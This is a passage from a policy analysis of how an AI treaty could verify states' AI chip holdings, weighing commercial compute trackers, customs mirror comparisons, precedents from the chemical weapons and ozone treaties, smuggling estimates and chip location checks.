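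Deliberate concealment is harder to catch. State A's statistics office can't report a military warehouse that nobody has told it about, and its staff can answer reviewers' questions honestly without revealing it. Senegal shows that a government can meet publication standards and still hide a great deal of debt. It has subscribed to the SDDS since 2017 and met its requirements on availability, frequency and timeliness, according to Channel Africa. Yet in February 2025 the country's Court of Auditors put central government debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7 percent of GDP, compared with the 74.4 percent the previous government had reported.

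Defenders reply that a false total has to agree with many other records. To hide a large data centre, a government may also have to alter customs entries, electricity statistics and company accounts, which different offices compile and investors may read. Each alteration adds people who could reveal the deception. This is a good argument when commercial cloud companies buy the chips openly, but a much weaker one when an army buys them through a front company and runs them on its own power supply.

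The large corrections in Argentina, Greece and Senegal also had a common political cause. Each came after an election brought in a new government with reason to expose its predecessor. Outside reviewers helped to establish the right figures, but the change of government led to the disclosures. An AI treaty could not count on a similar change in China, where the same party has governed since 1949.

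## The case for relying on commercial and academic compute trackers

Compute trackers can publish a figure without a government's consent or a change of government. Epoch AI and companies such as SemiAnalysis already publish estimates, and a treaty could adopt them from its first day.

Trackers are also quick. Epoch AI published its estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia on 6 November 2026, and its latest satellite images of the site date from August. The ozone treaty, by comparison, gives governments nine months after the end of the year to submit their reports. Trackers can also study the United States and China as freely as any other country, whereas the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in those two. Governments may have nothing better than the trackers' estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes its own estimate and expresses the hope that the US government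 has a credible one in secret.

A good tracker has reason to be accurate because the treaty does not assign it a tier and errors would damage its reputation. Whether that is enough to give its figures legal effect depends mostly on how it produces them.

### From company accounts to chip sales

Nvidia seldom discloses how many AI chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from that revenue. Analysts split it among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, and then estimate a price for each model from press and analyst reports:

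chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price.

If Nvidia earned $30 billion from its B200 chip in one quarter, it would have sold between 714,000 and 909,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the high and low estimates differ by nearly half a million H100-equivalents, or about half of State A's threshold, because of price uncertainty alone.

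Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more guesswork. Google buys them through Broadcom, so the analysts estimate how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from custom chips and subtract what other customers spent. They then divide the remainder by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, they mainly combine other analysts' estimates.

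Companies sometimes disclose a total, which allows a check:

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (first estimate) | 1.4 million |

The Nvidia estimates are fairly close. The first Trainium2 estimate was about 1.8 times too high, and Epoch AI now relies on Amazon's number.

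### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Sales figures don't show where the chips went, so Epoch AI also studies data centres. Its *Methodology* begins with news reports, company announcements and satellite images of freshly cleared land. Analysts then look for the equipment that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse, mainly large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Local permits often list the generators and their capacity.

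The analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove. From that they work back to the electricity the computers can use, and then to the chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment).

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. Finally, the analysts convert the chips to H100-equivalents. If they don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from what its owner was buying a few months before the site opened.

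Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI servers. The other four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They judged which buildings were running partly from water vapour above one tower and from the coloured ghosts that appear around fans when the blades are moving. They concluded that three buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B.

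That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. It is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Even if the Colossus figure were exact, the 90 percent interval for that share would run from 3 to 13 percent.

Satellites cannot show whether the racks inside are full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, explains that analysts multiplied each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. With every rack full, the estimate would be about 107,000. If such estimates determined a country's tier, its officials would have a reason to report low occupancy.

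### The 2026 estimates

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. These four led the list:

| Data centre | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
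| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by computing, because its chips do less computing per watt. Two of these sites would each put a country above State A's threshold of 1,000,000 without any other chips, so a country could exceed it by opening a single campus, and the estimate for that one site could decide the country's tier.

The growth figures also depend on what the tracker measures. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. That is down from roughly six times in 2023, and the signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the computing power of the total stock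 of chips has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that, over a single twelve-month period, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while ordinary computing speed grew 2.6 times. These figures are compatible, but a treaty that referred only to "computing capacity" would let each state choose whichever figure suited it.

Epoch AI calculates national shares of computing power by combining customs records with estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

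A separate dataset assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI notes that the dataset's total for China excludes smuggled chips, which by the group's median estimate would make up about a third of China's entire stock. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the ownership data to put China's share of gigawatts at around 11 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at about 15 percent of the large systems in its dataset.

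### What the trackers miss

Epoch AI believes its chip sales data leave out less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power. But a treaty that classifies states needs chip counts by country, and Epoch AI knows much less about where the chips are. Its data-centre database covers an estimated 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Its older supercomputer dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, which cites the group's documentation.

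For a single site, Epoch AI's estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An estimated total can be more accurate, because independent errors at different sites mostly cancel. If State A's 820,000 H100-equivalents were spread evenly over twenty sites and the errors were independent, the estimated total would be within about 8 percent of the true value 80 percent of the time. But an error that affects every site, such as a wrong assumption about the chips, would not cancel, and the total would omit any site that nobody had found.

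Trackers can easily miss several kinds of site. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of chips. Permits outside the United States may not be online. A military cluster on an existing base would be hard to find for all these reasons, and no press release would announce it. Trackers are therefore least reliable where a state has most reason to hide chips.

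China is the hardest large country to measure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count for SemiAnalysis, which covers more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds, is over 24 gigawatts. One difficulty is that the largest tenant doesn't file the annual report that American law requires of listed companies.

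Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output also vary widely. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, the research firm Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000, though the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI mostly followed SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's estimate would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents, which is below that interval, so the interval understates how much informed analysts disagree.

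Agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis on Huawei is weak confirmation, because their estimates may not be independent. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that it relies heavily on results that industry analysts share publicly, and that its work does not replace their private research. A treaty that averaged five trackers might therefore be drawing on only two independent sources.

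### Academic maps and the TOP500 list

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute also mapped computing power by country, by checking where the large cloud companies offer AI chips to customers. They found such locations in only about thirty countries. Their method has the same gaps as the OECD's similar one, but their map could save a treaty body work by identifying the many countries that are almost certainly far below the threshold.

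The TOP500 list has a longer record, having ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners run a standard speed test and submit the results themselves. China had 228 of the 500 entries in November 2019 and 47 in June 2025. Chinese institutions were still building supercomputers, including at least two that outside experts considered among the fastest in the world, but they had largely stopped submitting new ones. During those years, the United States placed Chinese supercomputing centres and chip designers under export restrictions, which made publicity risky.

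The TOP500 had no legal force, yet it still lost much of its coverage of one country. If a tracker's estimate could trigger treaty duties, every state near the threshold would have a similar reason to withhold permit records and restrict company disclosures and drone flights. Countries with open records would then be easier to place in the upper tier than countries without them.

### Private judgements with legal force

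Financial regulators have already tried giving private estimates legal effect. American bank regulators began using credit ratings in the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote recognised agencies' ratings into its capital rules for brokers. Firms could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many funds could buy only those bonds. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy has argued that agencies were by then selling "regulatory licences", which kept their value even when the ratings were inaccurate.

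The companies issuing the bonds usually paid for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to large numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings and find other standards. The SEC was still deleting references to ratings in 2023. The same law made rating agencies liable as experts if issuers quoted their ratings in certain offering documents, so the rating agencies refused permission to quote them. Because the rules required a rating in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, sales of those bonds were about to stop, and SEC staff had to suspend the requirement within days.

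An AI treaty could run into the same problem. If State A could sue a tracker for putting it in the wrong tier, a small research group that runs one might withdraw. The treaty's members would then have no one to apply their classification rule, and replacing the tracker could take years.

Banks manipulated LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts worth more than $300 trillion, by skewing the estimates used to calculate it. Each day a panel of banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Traders who stood to gain asked colleagues to submit higher or lower numbers. During the financial crisis, some banks also understated their borrowing costs to look healthier. In 2012 Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million in the first of many large settlements. Discarding the extremes did not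 prevent manipulation of LIBOR, so taking the median of several trackers might not prevent it either.

In 2013 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, administrators should base figures on real transactions where possible, manage conflicts of interest, publish their methods, consult users before changing them, keep records for audit and plan for the benchmark's end. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR rather than repair it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the main American successor, which is based on records of actual overnight loans.

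The comparison with LIBOR isn't exact, because trackers rely on many sources and several are hard for a state to control. But statements by Nvidia and Amazon are among the most useful of these sources. Securities law discourages the companies from lying to investors but often allows them to say less, and they might do so if their statements were helping to move their home country into the upper tier.

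### Risks and safeguards

Conflicts of interest are an obvious risk. Epoch AI sells custom research and advisory services, and SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies. Epoch AI has already had one controversy over funding. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test for AI models, but Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, after many of the contributing mathematicians had done their work. It later acknowledged that it should have been more open. Treaty members could reduce the risk by paying for trackers' work from a common fund, to which each member contributes a fixed share, and by requiring trackers to disclose every client that owns or sells AI chips.

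A change of method could reclassify a state even if its chips stayed the same. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds, which makes the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Chinese company Cambricon, worth 0.26 of an H100. Under the 16-bit definition in the draft by Scher and colleagues, one reported speed for the same chip would make it worth 0.35. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its cluster dataset says that the downloadable file changes daily, which is useful for research but unsuitable for law. A treaty would have to set conversion factors in advance, fix the method for the year, and specify a dated copy of the data.

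State A would also need enough detail to challenge an estimate, because a government could reasonably refuse duties based on a calculation it could not repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis's model is private and that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

The closure of a tracker is harder to guard against. British regulators could legally require LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing while users moved to other rates. A treaty body would have no such power over a research group unless the group's home state passed a law. Epoch AI's open licence would at least let a successor take over the existing data, but the successor would still need people able to continue the work.

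Governments can also pressure trackers and the satellite companies that supply them. In 2011 Argentina fined economists who published inflation estimates above the official figure, and opposition members of Congress, who had legal immunity, began to publish an average of the private estimates instead. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to images it supplied from Maxar (now Vantor), which also supplies Epoch AI. A treaty body should therefore buy images from companies in several countries.

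The last risk is that publishing the method, which the other safeguards require, helps states evade it. A state that knows that analysts count cooling fans can put them indoors, spread its chips among small sites or leave old equipment on a roof to confuse the analysts. Those measures cost money, and hiding a site doesn't remove the purchases from a supplier's accounts. Trackers could also publish their formulas but keep the timing of their images secret. Even so, the estimates would probably become less accurate once they had legal force.

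### Certifier, cross-check or trigger

Suppose a tracker estimates that State A has 1,010,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 750,000 to 1,350,000. If the tracker is the certifier, State A enters the upper tier even though its true total could easily be above or below the threshold. If the tracker then found an error as large as the one for Trainium2, the estimate would fall to about 560,000. State A would have good grounds to reject the original estimate, whereas India accepted the figure that ended its WTO exemption.

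The treaty could instead move a state up a tier only when the lower end of the interval passes 1,000,000. That would protect honest states but reward secrecy, because the less a tracker can find out, the wider its interval becomes. With an interval as wide as Horinger's, the central estimate would have to reach 2.25 million before the state changed tier, so trackers are poor certifiers under this rule too.

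Trackers would be much more useful as a cross-check on another certifier's work. Staff could compare State A's register with the tracker's list site by site. They might find a building with dozens of cooling units that isn't in the register, or a site that declares 12,000 chips but has enough power for 30,000. State A could answer with delivery records or invite someone to look. A mistake by the tracker would then lead to a few letters or a visit, but would not change any duties. The IAEA uses open-source information in much the same way.

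A trigger goes further by requiring the treaty body to open an inquiry when a published estimate meets a fixed test. One test would be whether a state declares less than the lower end of a tracker's 90 percent interval. If the intervals were accurate, about one honest state in twenty would trigger an inquiry by chance, or two a year if trackers covered forty countries. A more precise test would be whether two trackers, using different evidence, had identified an undeclared site above, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents. As with a gap in the chip balance, State A's tier would stay the same until inspectors had counted its chips.

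The first test would not open an inquiry into State A's declared 820,000, because the tracker's interval starts at 750,000. The second might, if the missing warehouse had visible cooling equipment. If the warehouse held unopened crates, neither test would work, so the treaty body would also need the power to open an inquiry on other evidence.

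## Whether shipment and customs records can expose a false declaration

Supporters of self-reporting and supporters of an inspectorate agree that State A should make the first count, but they disagree about whether records kept outside State A would expose a false one. If those records would, a treaty might manage with self-reporting and a small staff to compare documents. Otherwise, someone has to check the count in person.

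The main technique is mirror comparison, which means checking one party's record of a trade against the other party's record of the same trade:

mismatch = quantity the exporter recorded as sent − quantity the importer recorded as received.

If Taiwan recorded sending 50,000 chips to State A and State A recorded receiving 42,000, the records would differ by 8,000. State A can alter its own records but not Taiwan's. The comparison is useful only if both sides count the same goods in the same way.

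### Who holds the records

Most AI chips sold outside the United States are American designs made elsewhere, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, explains. American customs officers may never see a chip that an American company sold. The records are spread along the chain:

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Main gap |
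|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Silicon wafers processed, and chips packaged and tested, for each customer | A few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan | No information on the final buyer |
| Chip designer | Orders, invoices, serial numbers, warranty claims | Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei | Often covers only the first buyer |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which machine, and where it went | Companies such as Dell and Super Micro | The address may be a distributor's |
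| Distributor or reseller | Invoices and customs papers | Many companies in several countries | Small firms can close or forge papers |
| Data centre | Delivery notes, equipment lists, electricity bills | The operator, and State A's government if it asks | State A can alter or withhold them |

The factory records are the hardest for State A to influence, and they allow a check on the world total. If factories shipped 10 million H100-equivalents in a year and all countries together reported receiving 9.7 million, 300,000 would be missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* already estimates each leading chip designer's quarterly use of advanced wafers, packaging and specialised memory in 2024 and 2025. Such figures can show that chips are missing, but not which country has them. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a treaty would probably need a separate arrangement to get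 its records.

Finding out which country has the chips requires tracing them down the supply chain, where the records get worse. The US Commerce Department's export bureau tries to do this. According to Tavenner, it uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the difficulty partly to the bureau's very limited resources. A treaty secretariat would have no intelligence service and no power to punish companies, so it would probably do worse unless member governments ordered their companies to hand over the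 records.

### Why customs codes identify AI chips poorly

Customs offices sort goods by international codes, none of which is specific to AI chips, so analysts use broader codes instead. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, and code 847180, for servers and related equipment. In 2023, world imports were worth $304 billion under the first code and $35 billion under the second. The first code also covers the processors in ordinary laptops and many other machines. World Trade Atlas, which groups similar codes, warns that those codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

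Customs values are also a poor guide to computing power, since a certifier who knew the exact dollar value could still be wrong about the computing power by a factor of three. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all H100s, at an assumed $40,000 each including a share of the server, it would represent 80,000 H100-equivalents. If it were all newer B200 chips, at $33,000 to $42,000 each, it would represent about 190,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents.

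This is the best published use of mirror comparison on AI hardware, and it shows that large flows can leave a trace. Freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values do not, would not explain a sixfold difference. A better innocent explanation is that importers often record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a third country could then appear in China's import figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China. The data therefore support little more than the "consistent with" in the paper's title.

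The comparison also relied on China publishing the larger number. China had no treaty duty that depended on its imports, and the smugglers were evading American law. If import figures could move China into a higher tier, its customs office would have a reason to publish less detail or change how it classified servers.

Members could adopt a separate customs code for AI chips and the servers that contain them. Countries can already add their own digits to the international codes, but exporting and importing countries would have to add the same ones for their trade records to be comparable. Agreeing on a list of national codes would be quicker than changing the international codes, which are revised only about every five years.

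### Resale, re-export, rental and home production

When chips are resold, the buyer on the first invoice is not the final user. Bloomberg reported, according to AI Frontiers, that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A seller's records might have listed those chips as being in India. A buyer's ownership can be just as hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

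When chips are re-exported, they can appear in several countries' trade figures. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier. That figure could reflect Malaysia building a cloud industry or traders sending the machines on to China. That month, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, the Malaysian trade minister said in an interview relayed by Fortune (2025).

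Chips can also wait for months in one customs territory before they enter the import records of another. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100s, more than half of State A's threshold. Hong Kong has its own customs office, so mainland import records would not include them. A treaty that counted Hong Kong as part of China would have to combine both sets of records and remove trade between Hong Kong and the mainland to avoid counting chips twice.

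Cloud rental leaves no customs record of the computing. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Fortune (2025) relayed the story from the Wall Street Journal, and Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. Customs records would therefore not help a treaty that counts rented chips toward the renter's state.

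Chips that a country makes for itself have no foreign exporter, so mirror comparison cannot cover them. This matters most for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia within a year as the main source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Foreign records of memory chips and factory equipment might still give a rough upper limit on China's output, but they become less useful as China makes more of both itself. The United States is easier to check for now because many of its chips come from factories in Taiwan.

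### Chemical transfers that do not match

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best test of mirror comparison in a treaty. Its members report their imports and exports of certain chemicals each year, broken down by country. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, compare the importer's figure with the exporter's and write to the governments when the two differ by more than a set amount.

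For 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) declared 817 transfers above the reporting threshold, and 581 of them (71 percent) did not match, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The mismatches involved 92 states. The figures for 2023, which OPCW (2025) published last November, are almost the same, with mismatches in 567 of 807 transfers (70 percent), involving 89 states. Members had adopted guidelines in 2008 on how to report imports and exports, partly to reduce such mismatches, so guidance alone has not solved the problem.

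OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of these mismatches. An official types a wrong digit, gives litres instead of kilograms, or writes "1,500" in a country where the comma marks a decimal. Other officials report the weight of a whole mixture, or apply the reporting threshold to each company instead of to the country's total. Hardly anyone takes the mismatches as evidence of nearly ninety secret weapons programmes.

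In the OPCW's worked example, one country declares exports of 55 tonnes of a chemical to another, which declares imports of only 20 tonnes. The mismatch of 35 tonnes exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, so the OPCW writes to both countries. The exporter checks its files and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were a different chemical. Correcting its figure to 35 tonnes reduces the mismatch to 15, and the OPCW stops treating it as a discrepancy, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

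Most of these causes have a version for chips. An honest mistake can still leave State A with more chips than it declared, so the certifier has to ask what each cause implies for the stock:

| Cause of the mismatch | Version for chips | Were the chips in State A on 31 December? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | State A's clerks enter eight-chip servers as single chips | Yes |
| Wrong product | The exporter lists a weaker chip as an H100 | Yes, but they count for less |
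| Different thresholds | State A's customs office records only large consignments | Yes |
| Year-end shipment | Chips leave in December and arrive in January | No |
| Transit country | The exporter names State A, but the chips only pass through | No |
| Free port | Chips enter a free port without the customs office knowing | Perhaps |

A government can also reply that it has checked its records and found no error, which confirms its original figure. If the other government does the same, the OPCW has two confirmed figures that cannot both be right. The OPCW can leave the mismatch unresolved because no state's duties change when the numbers disagree. A treaty with automatic reclassification would need a rule for choosing between the two figures.

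The two governments' reports match much more often for the treaty's most dangerous chemicals, which include nerve agents. For 2023, members declared 29 transfers of these chemicals, and both governments had notified and declared 28 of them. These shipments are rare and officials watch them closely, so the comparison with bulk industrial chemicals is not entirely fair. But governments also notify these transfers one by one, whereas for bulk chemicals they add up a year's trade and compare the totals. Chip transfers could also be reported individually, because both governments can file a list of the serial numbers in each consignment. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which requires notice before any move of AI chips, would produce such a list.

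### The ozone treaty's one-sided records

The Montreal Protocol's export records are more complete than its import records. In 2024, exporters named the destination for 99 percent of the weight they reported, while importers named the source for only 72 percent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Of the 167 parties that reported imports, 71 named no source. Naming the source is voluntary, and a customs office in a small country may record only what came in.

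The treaty leaves most of the follow-up to governments. In May 2026, the secretariat sent the exporters' figures to the 161 countries they had named as destinations. It sends importers' figures only to exporters that ask for them, and 25 of the 71 countries it invited to ask had done so.

An AI treaty should make both entries compulsory, or at least the destination if it can get only one. State A benefits from reporting low imports, while the exporter improves its own tier by reporting that chips have left. These opposing incentives make mirror comparison promising for chips. However, an exporter near the threshold might exaggerate its shipments, so the certifier cannot simply accept the higher figure.

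Import and export totals can also differ because the two sides of the trade do not report on the same basis. In the ozone data for 2019, recorded world imports were 1.8 times recorded exports, probably because some large exporters were not yet reporting hydrofluorocarbons. By 2024, recorded exports were about 6 percent above imports. If a major chip exporter stayed outside an AI treaty, mirror comparison would fail for all its customers.

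### How many chips go missing

Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips already escape export records. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have entered China illegally in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They fed press reports and other public evidence into a probabilistic model, including a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. CNAS (2025) puts the implied total at around 100,000 H100s but calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. A seller may advertise the same chips twice, or advertise chips he doesn't have.

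Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range. Its firmest evidence, from indictments and investigative reporting, points to nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling is undetected. 300,000 known chips imply a total of 600,000 if half is undetected, and 3 million if nine-tenths is. Tavenner makes the same point about the undetected share, which no customs record can establish.

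Most of this evidence came from prosecutors and reporters working on individual cases, sometimes for years. C4ADS found diverted chips in six months of public government records, but it counted only chips that the records named and says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The smugglers were also private traders hiding from a foreign government. If State A's own government were hiding the chips, it would control the local customs office and police.

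### American rules on chip location

Location checks could replace some paperwork with direct observation. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such trackers help with a particular suspect, but they couldn't be used to count a country's chips.

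The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go much further by requiring a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In November 2026 it was still a bill, one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman (2026) expected in December. Her paper, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, though the department could still make them random.

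Whether the technology is ready is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

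The method at issue times a signal from the chip to a trusted server and back:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server in 4 milliseconds, round trip, is at most 400 kilometres from it. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. State A therefore could not make its chips appear to be in a distant country if that country had its own trusted server.

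Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. According to Tavenner's interview about their work, only physical inspection and this timing method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. That is a good argument for adding timing checks to a treaty. But the American bill covers exported chips, so it would not count those in the United States or those that Huawei makes in China. Timing checks also work only on chips that are switched on and connected, which excludes chips stored in a warehouse and probably those on most military networks.

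### State A's missing 80,000

In State A's chip balance, the receipts of 480,000 H100-equivalents came from its own import records. Suppose that exporters recorded 560,000 sent to it in the same year. The mismatch is 80,000, and using the exporters' figure changes the expected stock from 930,000 to

500,000 + 560,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 = 1,010,000.

State A declared 820,000. On its own import records it is below the threshold of 1,000,000, and on the exporters' records it is above.

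However, the expected stock is only 10,000 chips above the line. If slightly more than an eighth of the mismatch is chips that did not reach State A that year, the expected stock falls below the line again. One large delivery that left Taiwan on 28 December and arrived on 4 January could account for that many, provided no similar delivery was in transit at the previous New Year. But if State A's clerks had entered about 11,400 eight-chip H100 servers as single chips, that would explain the whole 80,000-chip mismatch, and State A would still belong in the upper tier even though nobody had lied.

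The high rate of honest mismatches makes it hard to infer fraud. Suppose that 5 percent of import records are deliberately false, that all of these produce a mismatch, and that 70 percent of honest records do too, as with chemicals. Then

chance that a mismatched record is false = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 7 percent.

The mismatch raises the probability that a record is false only from 5 percent to 7 percent. Suppose staff then ask both sides for delivery notes and serial numbers, and afterwards only 5 percent of honest records remain unexplained, compared with 80 percent of false ones. The probability that an unexplained record is false is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.0475), or about 46 percent. These rates are invented to illustrate why the follow-up matters much more than the first comparison.

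A certifier could reasonably refuse to certify 820,000 until State A explained the difference, but as with any gap in the chip balance, only an inspectors' count should change State A's tier. If the expected stock still has the standard error of 40,000 assumed earlier, the true total has roughly a 60 percent chance of being above the line, which is too close to an even chance to justify new duties.

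Matching records are weak evidence too. A smuggler who labels servers as office computers, or a trader who sends them through a country outside the treaty, may leave nothing to compare. Self-reporting with mirror comparison is probably enough for a country that makes no AI chips, buys them through large suppliers and declares 50,000, since only an enormous lie would affect its tier. It isn't enough for State A, which is too close to the threshold, or for China, which makes too many of its own chips.

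### A trial reconciliation

Governments could test how well this works for chips before signing a treaty. A trial would need a few willing participants from different parts of the supply chain, such as Taiwan as a manufacturer, Singapore or Malaysia as a trading hub, and Japan as a buyer. For one quarter, each would collect the serial numbers of AI chips that entered or left, and a joint team would match the lists.

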